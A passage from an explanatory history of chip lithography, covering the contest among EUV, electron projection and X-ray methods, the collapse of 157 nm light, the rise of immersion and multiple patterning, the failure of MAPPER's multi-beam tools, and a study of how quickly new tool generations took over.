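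Designers could reduce c somewhat by widening the beam, which keeps the electrons farther apart, or by shortening the column, which gives them less time to interact. However, a wider beam is harder to focus. *Space charge effects in projection charged particle lithography systems* points out that repulsion ultimately limits the throughput of both electron and ion projection, although diffraction does not limit their resolution.

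### From the bottom of the list to the top

Accounts of EUV's standing in 1997 differ. VerWey writes that a SEMATECH task force named X-ray, electron projection and ion projection as the likeliest successors, with EUV fourth. According to Diefendorff, SEMATECH listed five candidates that year and considered EUV the least likely. Semiconductor Digest, which covered a SEMATECH meeting in Colorado Springs that November, reported no ranking. Some attendees had hoped to cut five options to two or three, but the companies left intending to pursue at least four. X-ray lithography was the most developed option, but SCALPEL reportedly won a straw poll at the end of the meeting.

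These accounts are more consistent than they look. VerWey lists four methods and Diefendorff lists five because Diefendorff counts direct write, and both place EUV at or near the bottom. The straw poll shows only which method came first. The task force may also have reached its view separately from the meeting. Semiconductor Digest is the best guide to how firm these judgments were, since it reported within weeks, and it described people backing away from their own organisations' choices. Later accounts of EUV winning from behind rely partly on its own managers. VerWey's source for ranking it fourth is a history co-written by Chuck Gwyn, who directed Intel's EUV consortium. EUV was probably an outsider in 1997, but there was no official decision against it.

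The next vote, in December 1998, was clearer. About 110 SEMATECH representatives chose EUV as the most likely to succeed and put SCALPEL second, according to Nagel in *As the "next-generation" lithography (NGL) system, is extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUVL) more promising*, an encyclopedia debate on the two methods. SEMATECH then concentrated its support on those two methods. Supporters of X-ray and ion projection continued with their own money, so mask makers still had to consider four kinds of mask.

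At a later workshop, apparently in December 1999, the participants gave up on choosing a single winner. Electronic Design's *Lithographers Look To EUV And EPL For Future Solutions* reported that for 100 nm lines they favoured 193 nm light and 157 nm light, a proposed further step in conventional optics. For 70 nm lines they favoured 157 nm light, electron projection and EUV, and for 50 and 35 nm lines only electron projection and EUV. Optical tools had by then passed the 130 nm mark, which made the choice less urgent and gave electron projection and EUV more time.

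### What the methods would cost

Cost estimates for the candidates at the November 1997 meeting ran from $50 per layer for ion projection to more than $160 for direct write, while DUV cost less than $25. Several participants brought up Concorde, the supersonic airliner that lost out commercially to the slower Boeing 747. The reporters concluded that there might be no suitable successor to optics for general production.

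Estimates of which method would be cheapest depended on their assumptions. Gomei (1999), in *Cost analysis on the next-generation lithography technology*, compared X-ray, ion projection, EUV and SCALPEL using a model that included tools, throughput, resist and masks. In the model, X-ray was cheapest if several exposure machines shared one synchrotron. The American panel that visited Japan in 1990 had attached a similar condition. Gomei found that EUV would need a higher throughput to make up for its expensive machines and masks, that SCALPEL might not reach a competitive throughput, and that ion projection's complementary masks could raise its cost.

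SCALPEL's supporters argued that throughput mattered less than it used to. Optical masks for 130 nm chips needed expensive corrections to print features smaller than the wavelength, and SCALPEL masks did not. According to Harriott, chipmakers printed an average of 1,000 or fewer wafers with each mask for custom chips, about 2,000 for other logic and 3,000 for memory. At those volumes, a $30,000 mask adds $10 to the cost of each wafer layer for memory but at least $30 for custom chips. A slow tool with cheap masks could therefore suit custom chips, but hardly the high-volume factories that buy most tools. Harriott seems to have accepted this. "It is not interesting if it cannot do high throughput!" he told a conference in Belgium, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Next-generation litho is the focus of Belgium conference*.

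The EUV developers' estimates were optimistic on these points. The American laboratories told Diefendorff that a production machine would cost about $15 million, against $8 million to $10 million for a DUV tool, and that its cost per layer would match that of 157 nm light. They assumed 80 wafers an hour, but their prototype, as designed, would have processed about ten. Over five years at 90% uptime, a $15 million machine costs about $5 per exposure at 80 wafers an hour and $38 at ten. The laboratories also hoped to make a mask for $28,000 and use it on 4,000 wafers, which comes to $7 a wafer. Even Harriott's average for memory was fewer wafers per mask. At 1,000 wafers, the same mask would cost $28 a wafer, more than the total cost of a DUV layer in 1997.

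The $15 million also proved far too low. ASML's first preproduction EUV machine cost $120 million when it shipped in 2010. The cost models of 1997 to 1999 alone would have given the industry little reason to rank EUV first.

### Intel's money and the choice of partners

EUV did have a rich customer. In March 1997 Intel, Motorola and AMD, through a new company called EUV LLC, signed an agreement that promised the three government laboratories $250 million. Intel had searched for partners for half a year or more, Dunn wrote in *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*. Its co-founder Gordon Moore publicly appealed for support, telling an industry meeting that "we are placing our bet and we want you to join us", according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*. Semiconductor Digest judged that without the deal, EUV would have disappeared as an option for lack of federal support.

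In return, the members would get first refusal on the machines, royalties on sales, and early access to know-how that might put them two years ahead of other chipmakers. The arrangement gave Intel a reason to fund a tool it did not intend to build itself, but it also raised the question of who would build it.

Schacht and McLoughlin (1998), in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, a report for the US Congress, put Nikon's share of the market for exposure tools at 50%, Canon's at 29%, ASML's at 10%, and that of all American firms together at less than 10%. EUV LLC was negotiating a licence with Nikon, among others. Critics objected that a foreign competitor would receive technology that American taxpayers had paid for, and that Nikon might use it to drive the remaining US toolmakers out of business. Supporters answered that the consortium was now paying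 for the research and should be free to use the best manufacturers. The law did not bar foreign firms, but it gave preference to companies that would manufacture in the United States.

The government in effect kept the Japanese toolmakers out. It admitted ASML in 1999, with Intel's backing and over the objections of some officials. According to VerWey, ASML promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, to buy 55% of the parts for its EUV machines from US suppliers, and to share what it learned in EUCLIDES, the European EUV programme. Kaiser and Ockwell (1999), in *EUCLIDES*, reported that the programme's researchers had doubled the amount of EUV light reaching the wafer. Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis (2000), in *National Technology Policy in Global Markets*, thought the American agreement was better designed than its predecessors but was also an example of how hard it is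 to balance political and economic aims.

Gwyn and his co-author later wrote that the failure to foresee the ban on Japanese licensees had prevented healthy competition among EUV toolmakers. Research continued in Japan, where a national consortium ran its own EUV programme from 1998. But the ban separated Nikon, the largest toolmaker, from the best-funded EUV research, and Nikon put its main effort into electron projection. Politics therefore influenced which company would sell EUV machines more than it influenced whether EUV would beat its rivals.

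### Merit, money and the order of events

The dates show that neither early funding nor ASML's support can alone explain EUV's rise. Intel and its partners had pledged their money before the November 1997 meeting, but SCALPEL still won the straw poll there. VerWey suggests that ASML's entry into EUV LLC in 1999 increased enthusiasm for EUV and reduced it for rival technologies. That may be so, but ASML joined too late to explain the December 1998 vote.

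A year of well-funded research separated the two votes. By 2000 the laboratories had reduced the defects that their coating process added to masks by a factor of 30,000 in four years, though they needed another factor of a hundred. They had also built an instrument that could measure errors in a mirror's shape to a fraction of an atom's width. Switching the laser's target from solid gold to xenon gas in 1994 had already cut the debris that ruined mirrors by a factor of 100,000. These advances solved problems that had made EUV look impossible, and most of them resulted from the funding. Diefendorff gave Intel the main credit, for its funding and its lobbying at SEMATECH. Nagel reports the order of the 1998 vote but not the voters' reasons, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the lobbying from that of the research.

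EUV could also serve more generations of chips than its rivals. At a k1 of 0.55, light of 13.4 nm prints 74 nm lines with the prototype's NA of 0.1 and 29 nm lines with an NA of 0.25, which a six-mirror design could provide. The two extra mirrors would halve the light, but the kind of source, mask and resist could stay the same for several generations. X-ray users would have had to narrow the gap between mask and wafer with each generation. An electron projection tool could in principle print 35 nm lines too, but each generation would make it slower unless designers found a way to weaken the repulsion between electrons. For firms that had to build a whole supply chain from nothing, the prospect of doing it only once was a substantial advantage that a cost model for a single generation does not include.

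Few people thought the industry could afford to pursue both electron projection and EUV. Peter Silverman, who ran Intel's development of lithography equipment, said there were "not enough resources in the industry to develop both technologies". Diefendorff agreed, but he could not tell which method would win. Electron projection seemed closer to production. IBM and Nikon were aiming for 2003, and he thought a three-year lead might make it hard for EUV to catch up. Such a lead could plausibly have locked the industry into electron projection, but this did not happen because DUV tools went on to print the chips that had been expected to require it.

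Toolmakers and chipmakers hedged by backing more than one method. In June 1999, Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) noted that ASML was working on EUV, SCALPEL and ion projection at the same time. That November, ASML (1999) announced eLith, a joint venture with the American equipment maker Applied Materials to turn SCALPEL into a production tool. Lucent, Samsung, Texas Instruments and Motorola supported the venture, and Motorola was also a founding member of EUV LLC.

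ASML closed eLith in early 2001, saying that EUV would serve more generations and that electron projection had lower throughput. Both reasons are consistent with the physics, but ASML also had a commercial one. In October 2000 it had offered to buy Silicon Valley Group, the American toolmaker on which Intel had traditionally relied, and the purchase put it in a good position to win Intel's future orders. Support for EUV's other rivals also weakened within months. IBM, which had developed PREVAIL and had once been the leading investor in X-ray lithography, joined EUV LLC in March 2001 while continuing its electron work. Canon stopped its X-ray research the same year. In April, Sandia National Laboratories' *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-making Machine* announced the first full-scale EUV prototype. EUV LLC's director estimated that its light source still had to become ten times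 more powerful.

So in 2001 EUV, the leading method, was also too slow. But engineers could look for a brighter EUV source without giving up resolution, whereas raising the current in an electron beam directly blurs the image. The EUV source might still have proved impossible to build, and the industry kept paying for the attempt in large part because of Intel. Electron projection's own developers, however, had measured the limit on their method, and it would have applied even if they had had the larger budget.

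Nikon's experience supports this reading more strongly than ASML's. Nikon was the largest toolmaker in the 1990s and could not get an EUV LLC licence, so it had good reason to make electron projection work. Intel tried to steer it towards EUV, and in 2003 bought $90 million of its bonds partly for that purpose. Nikon continued its electron programme until 2005, when it gave up on selling the machines because they could not reach a competitive throughput. EUV was also struggling, and a keynote speaker at a lithography conference that year predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV".

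## How immersion and repeated exposure extended the old light, 2001–2018

Electron projection lost its chance because DUV tools kept printing finer lines than the roadmap had forecast. Yet at the end of the 1990s the industry did not expect to use 193 nm light for much longer. It planned to move to 157 nm light from a fluorine laser, and then to EUV. Derbyshire (1999) reported that 157 nm had become the most likely successor to 193 nm, and suggested that the best argument for it might be psychological. The lenses and masks needed new materials but otherwise resembled the old ones, so chipmakers saw it as a continuation of the technology they already used.

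### What 157 nm light required

By the resolution formula, going from 193 to 157 nm light makes lines 19% finer at the same NA and k1. But suppliers had to replace most of the materials in the light's path. Oxygen and water vapour absorb 157 nm light, so toolmakers had to fill the path with nitrogen. The glass in most 193 nm lenses also absorbs it, so lens makers had to use calcium fluoride, a crystal that 193 nm machines used for only a few lens elements.

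Growing lens-quality calcium fluoride crystal took about three months, according to the trade report *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003). Around 2001, researchers found that the crystal splits light into two polarisations that travel at slightly different speeds, which blurs the image. This happens even in stress-free crystal, although lens makers had blamed stress. *Higher NA, complex RET are stretching optical lithography to the limit* (Resor, 2002) put the effect at about four times stronger for 157 nm lenses than for 193 nm ones. Designers could cancel most of it by combining lens elements cut along different crystal directions, but this caused a delay of six months to a year.

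Resor described the first resists as about as transparent as aluminium. By 2002 ten research groups were working on better ones, and Asahi Glass had a fluorine-based resist as sensitive as DUV resists, but it still resisted etching poorly.

The mask cover, or pellicle, was a harder problem. It is a thin transparent film held a short distance from the mask so that dust on it is out of focus and does not print. DuPont Photomasks had tried 58 polymers in more than 300 formulations. Its best film survived several wafers but needed to last a hundred times longer. Lin (2004), in *Immersion lithography and its impact on semiconductor manufacturing*, put the life of such films lower, at no more than ten exposures, too few for a single wafer. The alternative was a silica plate 0.3 mm thick. But Ronse pointed out that a plate this thick acts as an extra optical element, so toolmakers would have had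 to mount it very accurately and redesign the lens around it.

### Why chipmakers dropped it

Intel, one of the first supporters of 157 nm light, abandoned it in May 2003. "We wanted to use [157 nm] very badly," said Intel's Peter Silverman. To start production in 2007, Intel needed development tools by the end of 2004, but it concluded that the tools, pellicles and masks would all be late. A late tool also earns less because it can be used for fewer generations of chips. Schott Lithotec, which made the calcium fluoride for the lenses, disagreed and promised suitable lenses by 2007. Texas Instruments and IBM still supported 157 nm in public, and ASML intended to keep building the machines until other customers followed Intel.

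The industry stopped most work on 157 nm lithography in 2004. Ronse thought that early progress on immersion, which puts water between the lens and the wafer, "really killed" 157 nm, more than the technical difficulties did. His explanation fits the firms that had stayed with 157 nm better than it fits Intel. In 2003 Intel planned to raise the NA of ordinary 193 nm lenses to 0.93, without water. According to Freebody, in *Preserving Moore's Law Pushes Lithography to its Limits*, Intel adopted immersion only for its 32 nm generation of chips, one generation after others.

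Estimates of what suppliers had spent on 157 nm light ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to the "billions" reported in InternetNews' *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation*. The industry abandoned this favoured form of photolithography despite that spending and the support of the leading toolmakers, which counts against the simple view that past investment decides the winner. But immersion reused even more of the existing equipment than 157 nm light would have, so compatibility with the old tools still mattered a great deal. Some of the spending was also useful elsewhere. Ronse traced the mirror-and-lens designs in later immersion machines, better calcium fluoride and some water-repelling resists to the 157 nm programme.

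### Water under the lens

Microscopists had long used a drop of liquid to see finer detail. Lithographers had experimented with the idea since the 1980s, but most planned to save it until they ran out of shorter wavelengths. In 2001 Switkes and Rothschild, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, revived it as a way to extend 157 nm light. Burn Lin of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC saw that it could replace 157 nm light instead. In July 2002 he told more than 200 people at a SEMATECH workshop on 157 nm lithography that 193 nm light in water was more likely to succeed.

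The arithmetic favoured him. Light slows down in water, whose refractive index at this wavelength is about 1.44, and its wavelength shrinks in proportion:

193 nm / 1.44 = 134 nm

In water, 193 nm light has a wavelength of about 134 nm, which is 15% shorter than 157 nm. Water does not change the light's frequency or the energy of each photon, which determines how the light interacts with materials. Lin (2006) explained in *Optical lithography—present and future challenges* that chipmakers could therefore keep their lasers, mask materials and pellicles, and most of their lens materials and resist chemistry.

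Immersion leaves λ at 193 nm in the resolution formula but raises the NA in proportion to the refractive index. In air the NA cannot exceed 1, and reaching 0.93 was already difficult and expensive. The same angle in water gives an NA of 1.44 × 0.93, or 1.34. If the toolmaker keeps the NA the same, the light reaches the wafer closer to vertical and the depth of focus increases. At an NA of 0.9, Lin's formula for large angles gives about 80% more depth of focus in water than in air.

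The largest NA that toolmakers achieved with water is 1.35. With k1 at its minimum of 0.25, the limit for a single exposure is:

0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 36 nm

This limit is the half-pitch, the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps, and production machines come close to it at 38 nm. A liquid with a higher refractive index could in principle print finer lines, but the lens material would then limit the resolution. *Shrink, an expanding (litho) market* (van den Brink, 2007), a talk by a senior ASML executive, estimated the gain from a new liquid without new lens glass at 4%, too little to repay the investment.

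### Bubbles, stains and particles

The optics were sound, but the water had to stay clean and uniform while the wafer moved quickly past the lens. Water can trap bubbles, leave stains and carry particles. Uneven temperature changes the water's refractive index and cools parts of the wafer, which harms focus and overlay. In December 2002, more than 100 lithography experts asked SEMATECH to help find out within six months whether immersion could work, Semiconductor Digest (2002) reported.

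Toolmakers chose to keep the water in a small puddle under the lens, held in place by a hood, while the wafer moved beneath it. Lin's 2006 article describes how engineers dealt with the resulting faults:

- They removed dissolved gas from the water, so small bubbles dissolved before they could print. Most of the remaining bubbles came from turbulence at the gap around the wafer's edge, which a flexible ring could seal.
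- They rinsed the wafer after exposure and before baking, to wash away drying stains. In one test this cut the number of defects from 170 to 70.
- They changed the order in which the machine exposed the fields, so that particles shed by the hood mostly landed on areas it had already printed. Together with the other measures, this brought one batch down to an average of 4.8 defects a wafer, but it cost about 15% of throughput.

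Lin also compared memory test chips on which one layer had been exposed either dry or by immersion. Of the 142 chips made each way, 62 worked after dry exposure and 72 after immersion. The extra depth of focus had saved more chips than the water had spoiled. This was a single comparison on a development line by immersion's leading advocate, but factories soon had their own results.

Lin and his colleagues saw the first wafer from a scanning immersion machine in October 2003, and TSMC ordered a machine from ASML that December. According to Van den Brink, immersion entered production in 2006 after three years of development, compared with seven for dry 193 nm light and nine for 248 nm. Immersion improved resolution by 44%, more than the 28% gained from the move from 248 to 193 nm.

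### Printing one layer in several passes

Below 36 nm, chipmakers had to build each dense layer in more than one pass, which is called multiple patterning. In litho-etch-litho-etch, the factory divides the lines between two masks, with neighbouring lines on different masks. It prints the first set and etches it into a hard film, then coats the wafer with fresh resist and prints the second set in the gaps. The fresh resist is needed because ordinary resist adds up the light from both exposures, which would wash out the fine pattern.

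Engineers disagreed about whether chipmakers could afford a second exposure. Eli Yablonovitch, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the journalist Hogan that it was equivalent to halving the wavelength, and that a tool with half the wavelength would cost far more than twice as much. Tony Yen of SEMATECH replied that chipmakers would be "hit twice", because they would pay for more masks and lose throughput.

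Repeated exposure also made line spacing depend on alignment. In a single exposure, the mask fixes the distance between neighbouring lines. With two exposures, an overlay error of 3 nm makes one gap 3 nm wider and the next 3 nm narrower.

Spacer patterning avoids this problem. The factory prints a set of temporary lines and coats them evenly with a thin film. It etches the film away from the flat surfaces, which leaves a strip standing on each side of every line, and then removes the lines. Two narrower lines now replace each printed one, and their position depends on the thickness of the film, which factories can control very closely. Repeating the process with these strips as the temporary lines produces four lines for each original. In *EUV Lithography*, Arnold estimated that one round could lower the practical limit from 40 nm to 20 nm, and two rounds could lower it to 10 nm.

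Van den Brink's 2007 talk set out what each method demands of the lithography machine:

| | Single exposure | Litho-etch-litho-etch | Spacer patterning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay error allowed (share of line width) | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Line-width error allowed | 7% | 3.5% | 3% |
| Masks | 1 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Process steps, relative to single exposure | 1 | 2 | 3–4 |

The allowed overlay error for a 32 nm line falls from 6.4 nm to 2.2 nm with litho-etch-litho-etch. Chipmakers could not have met this limit if ASML had not kept improving its immersion machines.

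Spacers, however, produce only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further masks to cut the lines into separate wires, and designers have to give up bends. Van den Brink (2014) estimated in *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond* that a chip of the 10 nm generation would be 15% larger if it used only straight lines. Splitting a pattern between two masks also fails when three contact holes all sit at the minimum distance from one another, because two of the holes would have to share a mask.

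Errors also accumulate when each pattern lines up with an earlier one that was itself slightly off. In an example from Lin's *Immersion & EUV Lithography*, the error between the most indirectly linked patterns is more than five times the error between two directly aligned patterns.

### Thirty-four steps against nine

ASML used the growing number of steps to argue for EUV. Van den Brink's 2014 slides give these counts, in which names such as "7 nm" denote a generation of chips and no longer the size of any feature:

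| Generation | Lithography steps | Overlay measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 6 | 7 |
| 20 nm | 8 | 9–11 |
| 10 nm | 23 | 36–40 |
| 7 nm, immersion only | 34 | 59–65 |
| 7 nm, EUV only | 9 | 12 |

The 34 and the 9 on the slides count masks for only seven groups of layers, though people often quote them as totals for a whole chip. A chip has dozens of other layers, which a factory would print with DUV light in either case. The comparison is also a poor guide to cost. eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML* put the price of a production EUV machine at $100 million to $120 million, twice that of an immersion machine. By early 2016, EUV tools were exposing about 75 wafers an hour and ASML's newest immersion tools about 275. On these figures, the machine cost of one EUV exposure was about seven times that of an immersion exposure.

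An EUV exposure therefore had to replace several immersion exposures to pay for itself. Mark Phillips of Intel said in Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* that it had to eliminate at least three immersion masks and the associated etching and deposition. ASML was more favourable to EUV. It estimated that a complex 10 nm layer cost 70% more with four immersion exposures than with one EUV exposure, and judged the immersion pattern too poor to use anyway. ASML sold both kinds of machine but badly wanted customers for EUV, and its slides do not give the EUV throughput it assumed.

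Timing mattered as much as cost. Greg McIntyre of IMEC explained that a chipmaker has to settle on its process about two years before production begins, so that designers can work to its rules. For 7 nm chips this meant deciding around the end of 2015, when EUV tools were available only 70 to 80% of the time. TSMC chose immersion with multiple patterning and planned to introduce EUV one generation later. It began volume production of the first 7 nm chips in 2018, without EUV.

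In 2007 van den Brink called double patterning a way to "bridge" the gap until EUV matured, and expected to need EUV at a half-pitch of 32 nm. Chipmakers ended up relying on multiple patterning for more than a decade. They stayed with immersion because EUV was late and each additional pass used machines they already knew how to run, but Samsung, Intel and GlobalFoundries all told Semiconductor Engineering that they wanted EUV or were finding immersion hard to extend.

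### Many electron beams and a moving target

As the number of masks grew, maskless methods looked more attractive. Repulsion between electrons made a single beam slow, so several groups tried dividing the current among thousands of beams. Even Lin, who had done much for immersion, called multi-beam direct write a "dark horse" in 2006 and thought it might be the most economical method at 32 nm and below.

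The best-known attempt came from MAPPER Lithography, which was spun off from Delft University of Technology in 2000. Its machine divided electrons from one source into many small beams and could switch each one on and off separately as the wafer moved underneath. A later version had 65,000 beams, according to Stegemann (2018), a MAPPER engineer. At the dose of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre used earlier, exposing a whole 300 mm wafer in an hour takes a total current of 5.9 microamperes. Each of the 65,000 beams then carries 0.09 nanoamperes, so the electrons within it repel each other only slightly.

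The difficulty becomes controlling the beams. A machine that draws in 5 nm squares must set nearly 800 billion of them every second to finish one wafer an hour, with all the beams in the right place and equally strong. At an industry meeting in January 2005, engineers listed throughput, funding, data handling, beam calibration and the joining of neighbouring strips among the main problems.

The developers at that meeting were still hopeful. *SEMATECH Meeting Identifies Challenges to Maturing Maskless Lithography* (2005) records that MAPPER promised a small-field machine running at one wafer an hour that year, a full-field production tool by the end of 2006, and eventually 10 wafers an hour at a half-pitch of 45 nm. IMS, part of a European group, proposed to send one broad beam through a plate of programmable openings and expected five wafers an hour. Advantest of Japan aimed for nine wafers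 an hour with 16 separate columns. Most people at the meeting expected maskless tools to fill a niche in the near term rather than replace immersion or EUV. The American company KLA later developed REBL, which reflected electrons off a chip with about a million switchable spots, but never brought it to market.

In 2018 MAPPER still had not met its original goals. Stegemann gave its output as more than 450 wafers a month, which is about 0.6 an hour if the machine never stops. In a standard test, the prototype at CEA-Leti, a French research institute, was slower. It took just under an hour to expose 100 fields of 5 by 5 mm, or 3.5% of the area of a 300 mm wafer. It printed lines with a half-pitch of 60 nm and an overlay error of 25 nm. Immersion tools had meanwhile gone from 45 nm to about 20 nm with the help of spacers, and ASML had specified an overlay error below 3.5 nm on finished wafers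 for its 2015 model. MAPPER would have been far behind when it closed even if it had met its 2005 goals.

MAPPER, which employed about 270 people, ran out of money and went bankrupt on 28 December 2018. The Dutch state had given it €21.4 million in support in 2010, Computable reported. But the company's accountant warned year after year that it might not survive, and it finally failed when the government called in its loans, according to Computable's *Mapper Lithography is failliet, wellicht doorstart* (2018). A month after the bankruptcy, ASML (2019) agreed to buy MAPPER's patents and other intellectual property and offered jobs to most of the staff.

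MAPPER's failure is harder to interpret than that of electron projection, whose developers had measured a physical limit. MAPPER's many weak beams largely avoided that limit, and a richer company might have got much further. It is doubtful that even such a company could have caught up, because MAPPER's machine was more than a hundred times slower than an immersion tool and had several times the overlay error, while sales of immersion tools funded further improvements every year.

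Multi-beam machines, which were meant to make masks unnecessary, did succeed in writing them, and mask makers became their customers. IMS turned to this market and released its first commercial multi-beam mask writer, with about 262,000 beams, in 2016. A mask that takes ten hours to write and then prints 5,000 wafers adds only about seven seconds of writing time per wafer. Multiple patterning had also increased the number of masks that each chip needed.

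## Why some lithography tools took over quickly and others never did

Immersion tools overtook dry 193 nm tools about four years after their first sale, while 157 nm light, which the industry had planned to adopt before immersion, never reached production. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, the business-school researchers Adner and Kapoor (2016) tried to explain such differences by studying ten new generations of lithography tool that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. At launch, each had better resolution than the market leader, and chipmakers knew about it and wanted finer lines. Yet some took over within a year or two, others needed more than a decade, and three never took over.

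### Two variables and how to measure them

In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click*, Kapoor compared a new lithography tool to an excellent camera with only poor film available. One of the study's two variables is therefore how much new work mask and resist makers must do before the tool is useful, and the other is how far the old tool can still improve.

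Adner and Kapoor counted articles on mask or resist problems for each new tool in the trade journal Solid State Technology from 1961 to 2010. They left out any that appeared more than five years after the tool's launch. They coded tools above the average of 4.6 articles as "high" and the rest as "low".

For the old tool, they compared the best model on sale when the new tool appeared with the best one sold afterwards. They took each model's resolution (R), wavelength (λ) and NA from published specifications and calculated k1 = R × NA / λ. This let them distinguish gains due to larger lenses (NA) from gains due mostly to better masks and resists (k1). They again coded the result as high or low.

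The consultancy VLSI Research supplied sales data. The researchers measured the time to dominance from a tool's first commercial sale to the first year its market share exceeded the old leader's. They also interviewed 32 experts from toolmakers, chipmakers, suppliers and other organisations, most with more than 20 years in the industry. The experts agreed with the coding of mask and resist problems.

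### Ten launches

The 2011 draft of the paper lists all ten cases. *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, by the same researchers (Semiconductor Digest, 2007), gives somewhat different times. G-line tools use mercury light of 436 nm, and I-line tools use mercury light of 365 nm.

| New tool | Leader it faced | New mask and resist work | Leader's room to improve | Years to dominance (2011) | Years to dominance (2007) |
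|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Contact | Low | Low | 2 | 1 |
| Projection | Proximity | Low | Low | 2 | 4 |
| G-line | Projection | Low | Low | 5 | 4 |
| 193 nm immersion | Dry 193 nm | Low | Low | 4 | – |
| I-line | G-line | Low | High | 7 | 6 |
| 248 nm | I-line | High | High | 11 | 12 |
| Dry 193 nm | 248 nm | High | High | 11 | About 11 |
| 157 nm | Dry 193 nm | High | High | Never | – |
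| Electron beam | Projection | High | Low | Never | Never |
| X-ray | Projection | High | Low | Never | Never |

The four fastest tools took about three years on average to take over. They could use existing masks and resists with modest changes, and the leading tools they replaced had little room to improve. Contact and proximity printers had no lens to enlarge, and projection tools were near the limit of their mirrors.

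I-line also needed little new work on masks and resists, but competing G-line tools kept improving for six years after Nikon launched the first I-line tool in 1985. Canon chose to build larger lenses for G-line instead of moving to I-line. I-line gained a large share of the market only when G-line tools stopped improving.

Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that industry roadmaps gave new technologies three to five years to reach the mainstream, but that more often than not they took twice as long or never did. In a related study, he found that being first to market with a new tool was a disadvantage when masks and resists lagged far behind, because customers could not yet benefit from the tool.

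### The resist for 248 nm light

The first 248 nm tools went on sale in 1988, but IBM had begun work on their resist almost a decade earlier. Distillations' *Patterning the World* recounts that IBM expected new projection machines from PerkinElmer, whose mercury lamp could print at 365, 313 or 248 nm. At 248 nm the lamp gave only a thirtieth as much light. Exposures thirty times longer would have made the factory far too slow, so IBM needed a lamp thirty times brighter or a resist thirty times more sensitive. Lasers seemed likely to give enough light, but Semiconductor Digest notes that engineers doubted they would run reliably.

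In 1979 Grant Willson, a chemist at IBM's San Jose laboratory, and Jean Fréchet, a visiting polymer chemist, thought of a resist in which a single photon would set off a chain reaction. They began with a polymer that falls apart from end to end once its chain breaks. Hiroshi Ito, who joined them in 1980, found that light alone had little effect. When he added a compound that releases acid under light, about half the polymer broke down. With a salt from General Electric that releases a stronger acid, all of it broke down at a hundredth of the usual dose. But the exposed resist turned to vapour, which would have contaminated the machine, and the polymer offered little protection during acidic etching.

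The team then mixed the salt with a sturdier polymer that carried side groups called tBOC. Light makes the salt release acid, which cuts tBOC groups off the polymer during baking. Each cut releases more acid, which cuts other groups. The altered polymer dissolves differently from the rest.

The tBOC resist was 100 to 200 times as sensitive as conventional resists, and IBM chose it for a memory chip with 1 µm features. But in production trials at Burlington, Vermont, its sensitivity varied widely, and sometimes its surface formed a skin that would not dissolve. A colleague who had worked on disk drives suspected "something in the air" and offered surplus air filters, which solved the problem. By 1986 IBM was making the chips in volume. Maltabes, Holmes and colleagues (1990) reported in *1X deep-UV lithography with chemical amplification for 1-micron DRAM production* that the PerkinElmer machine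 had also needed modification.

Other chipmakers took much longer. IBM had used the resist in negative form, in which the exposed areas stay on the wafer. Ito (2008) recalled in *Rise of chemical amplification resists from laboratory curiosity to paradigm* that positive resists for 248 nm faced a "devastating" problem if wafers waited between exposure and baking. Traces of alkaline substances in the air contaminated the surface and could neutralise the acid before it had acted on the resist. Chemists eventually made resists that tolerated ordinary factory air, which persuaded the rest of the industry to adopt them.

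Adner and Kapoor tracked this work by counting papers at the annual lithography conference. The first paper on 248 nm resist appeared in 1984, and the number of papers peaked in 1994, six years after the tools went on sale. It then fell sharply, just as sales of the tools began to grow quickly.

I-line tools, which use 365 nm light, were improving in the meantime. Their resolution went from 500 nm to 350 nm, a 30% improvement. Switching to 248 nm light makes lines 32% finer at the same NA and k1, so a 248 nm tool that was otherwise no better than the earlier i-line tools would have lost almost all its advantage. Adner and Kapoor credit the i-line improvement to masks that shift the phase of light. But Ronse reported that chipmakers were reluctant to use these masks in production, so better lenses and resists may explain more of the improvement.

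The IBM story suggests that chemistry caused only part of the delay. IBM was printing with 248 nm light two years before the study's launch date, on a machine the study would class as a projection tool. It kept its use of filtered air secret into the early 1990s, when competing resist makers brought out their own versions. Secrecy may therefore account for some of the 11 years, but probably the smaller part, because other chipmakers needed finer features and positive resists, which IBM's process did not provide.

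### The dispute over X-ray lithography

Henderson attributes the long survival of optical lithography to unexpected progress in lenses, resists and factory practice, which raised the standard X-ray lithography had to meet. Adner and Kapoor attribute X-ray lithography's failure largely to problems with its own masks and resists.

Adner and Kapoor disagree with Henderson partly because they group the tools differently. Henderson treated optical lithography as one technology that kept improving, while Adner and Kapoor divided it into eight generations. The projection tools that led the market when X-ray machines went on sale in 1978 improved little afterwards, but they were displaced by G-line tools, which appeared the same year, rather than by X-ray machines. Henderson counted G-line as progress in the old technology, and Adner and Kapoor counted it as a new competitor.

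The evidence on masks supports Adner and Kapoor. Peckerar and Maldonado's *X-ray lithography* (1993) identified the need for a defect-free, same-size mask as the major barrier to near-term success. Adner and Kapoor's argument about resists is weaker. They wrote that electron-beam and X-ray lithography lacked suitable amplified resists, but the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Chemical amplification photoresist* records that both had them in the second half of the 1980s. Having these resists did not lead to either method being widely adopted.

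Henderson acknowledged that robust X-ray masks had been surprisingly hard to develop and that powerful sources were almost prohibitively expensive. Progress in optics made the mask problem worse. The first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 µm, but by 1994 they had to print features close to 0.1 µm to replace optical tools. If a mask error can be at most a tenth of the feature's width, shrinking features from 1 µm to 0.1 µm cuts the tolerance from 100 nm to 10 nm.

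The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, and Siegle combined them in SemiWiki. X-ray lithography was not ready when projection tools stopped improving, and G-line tools arrived before it could catch up. Even if optics had then stopped at 1 µm, X-ray users would still have needed good masks and an affordable source.

### How much ten cases can support

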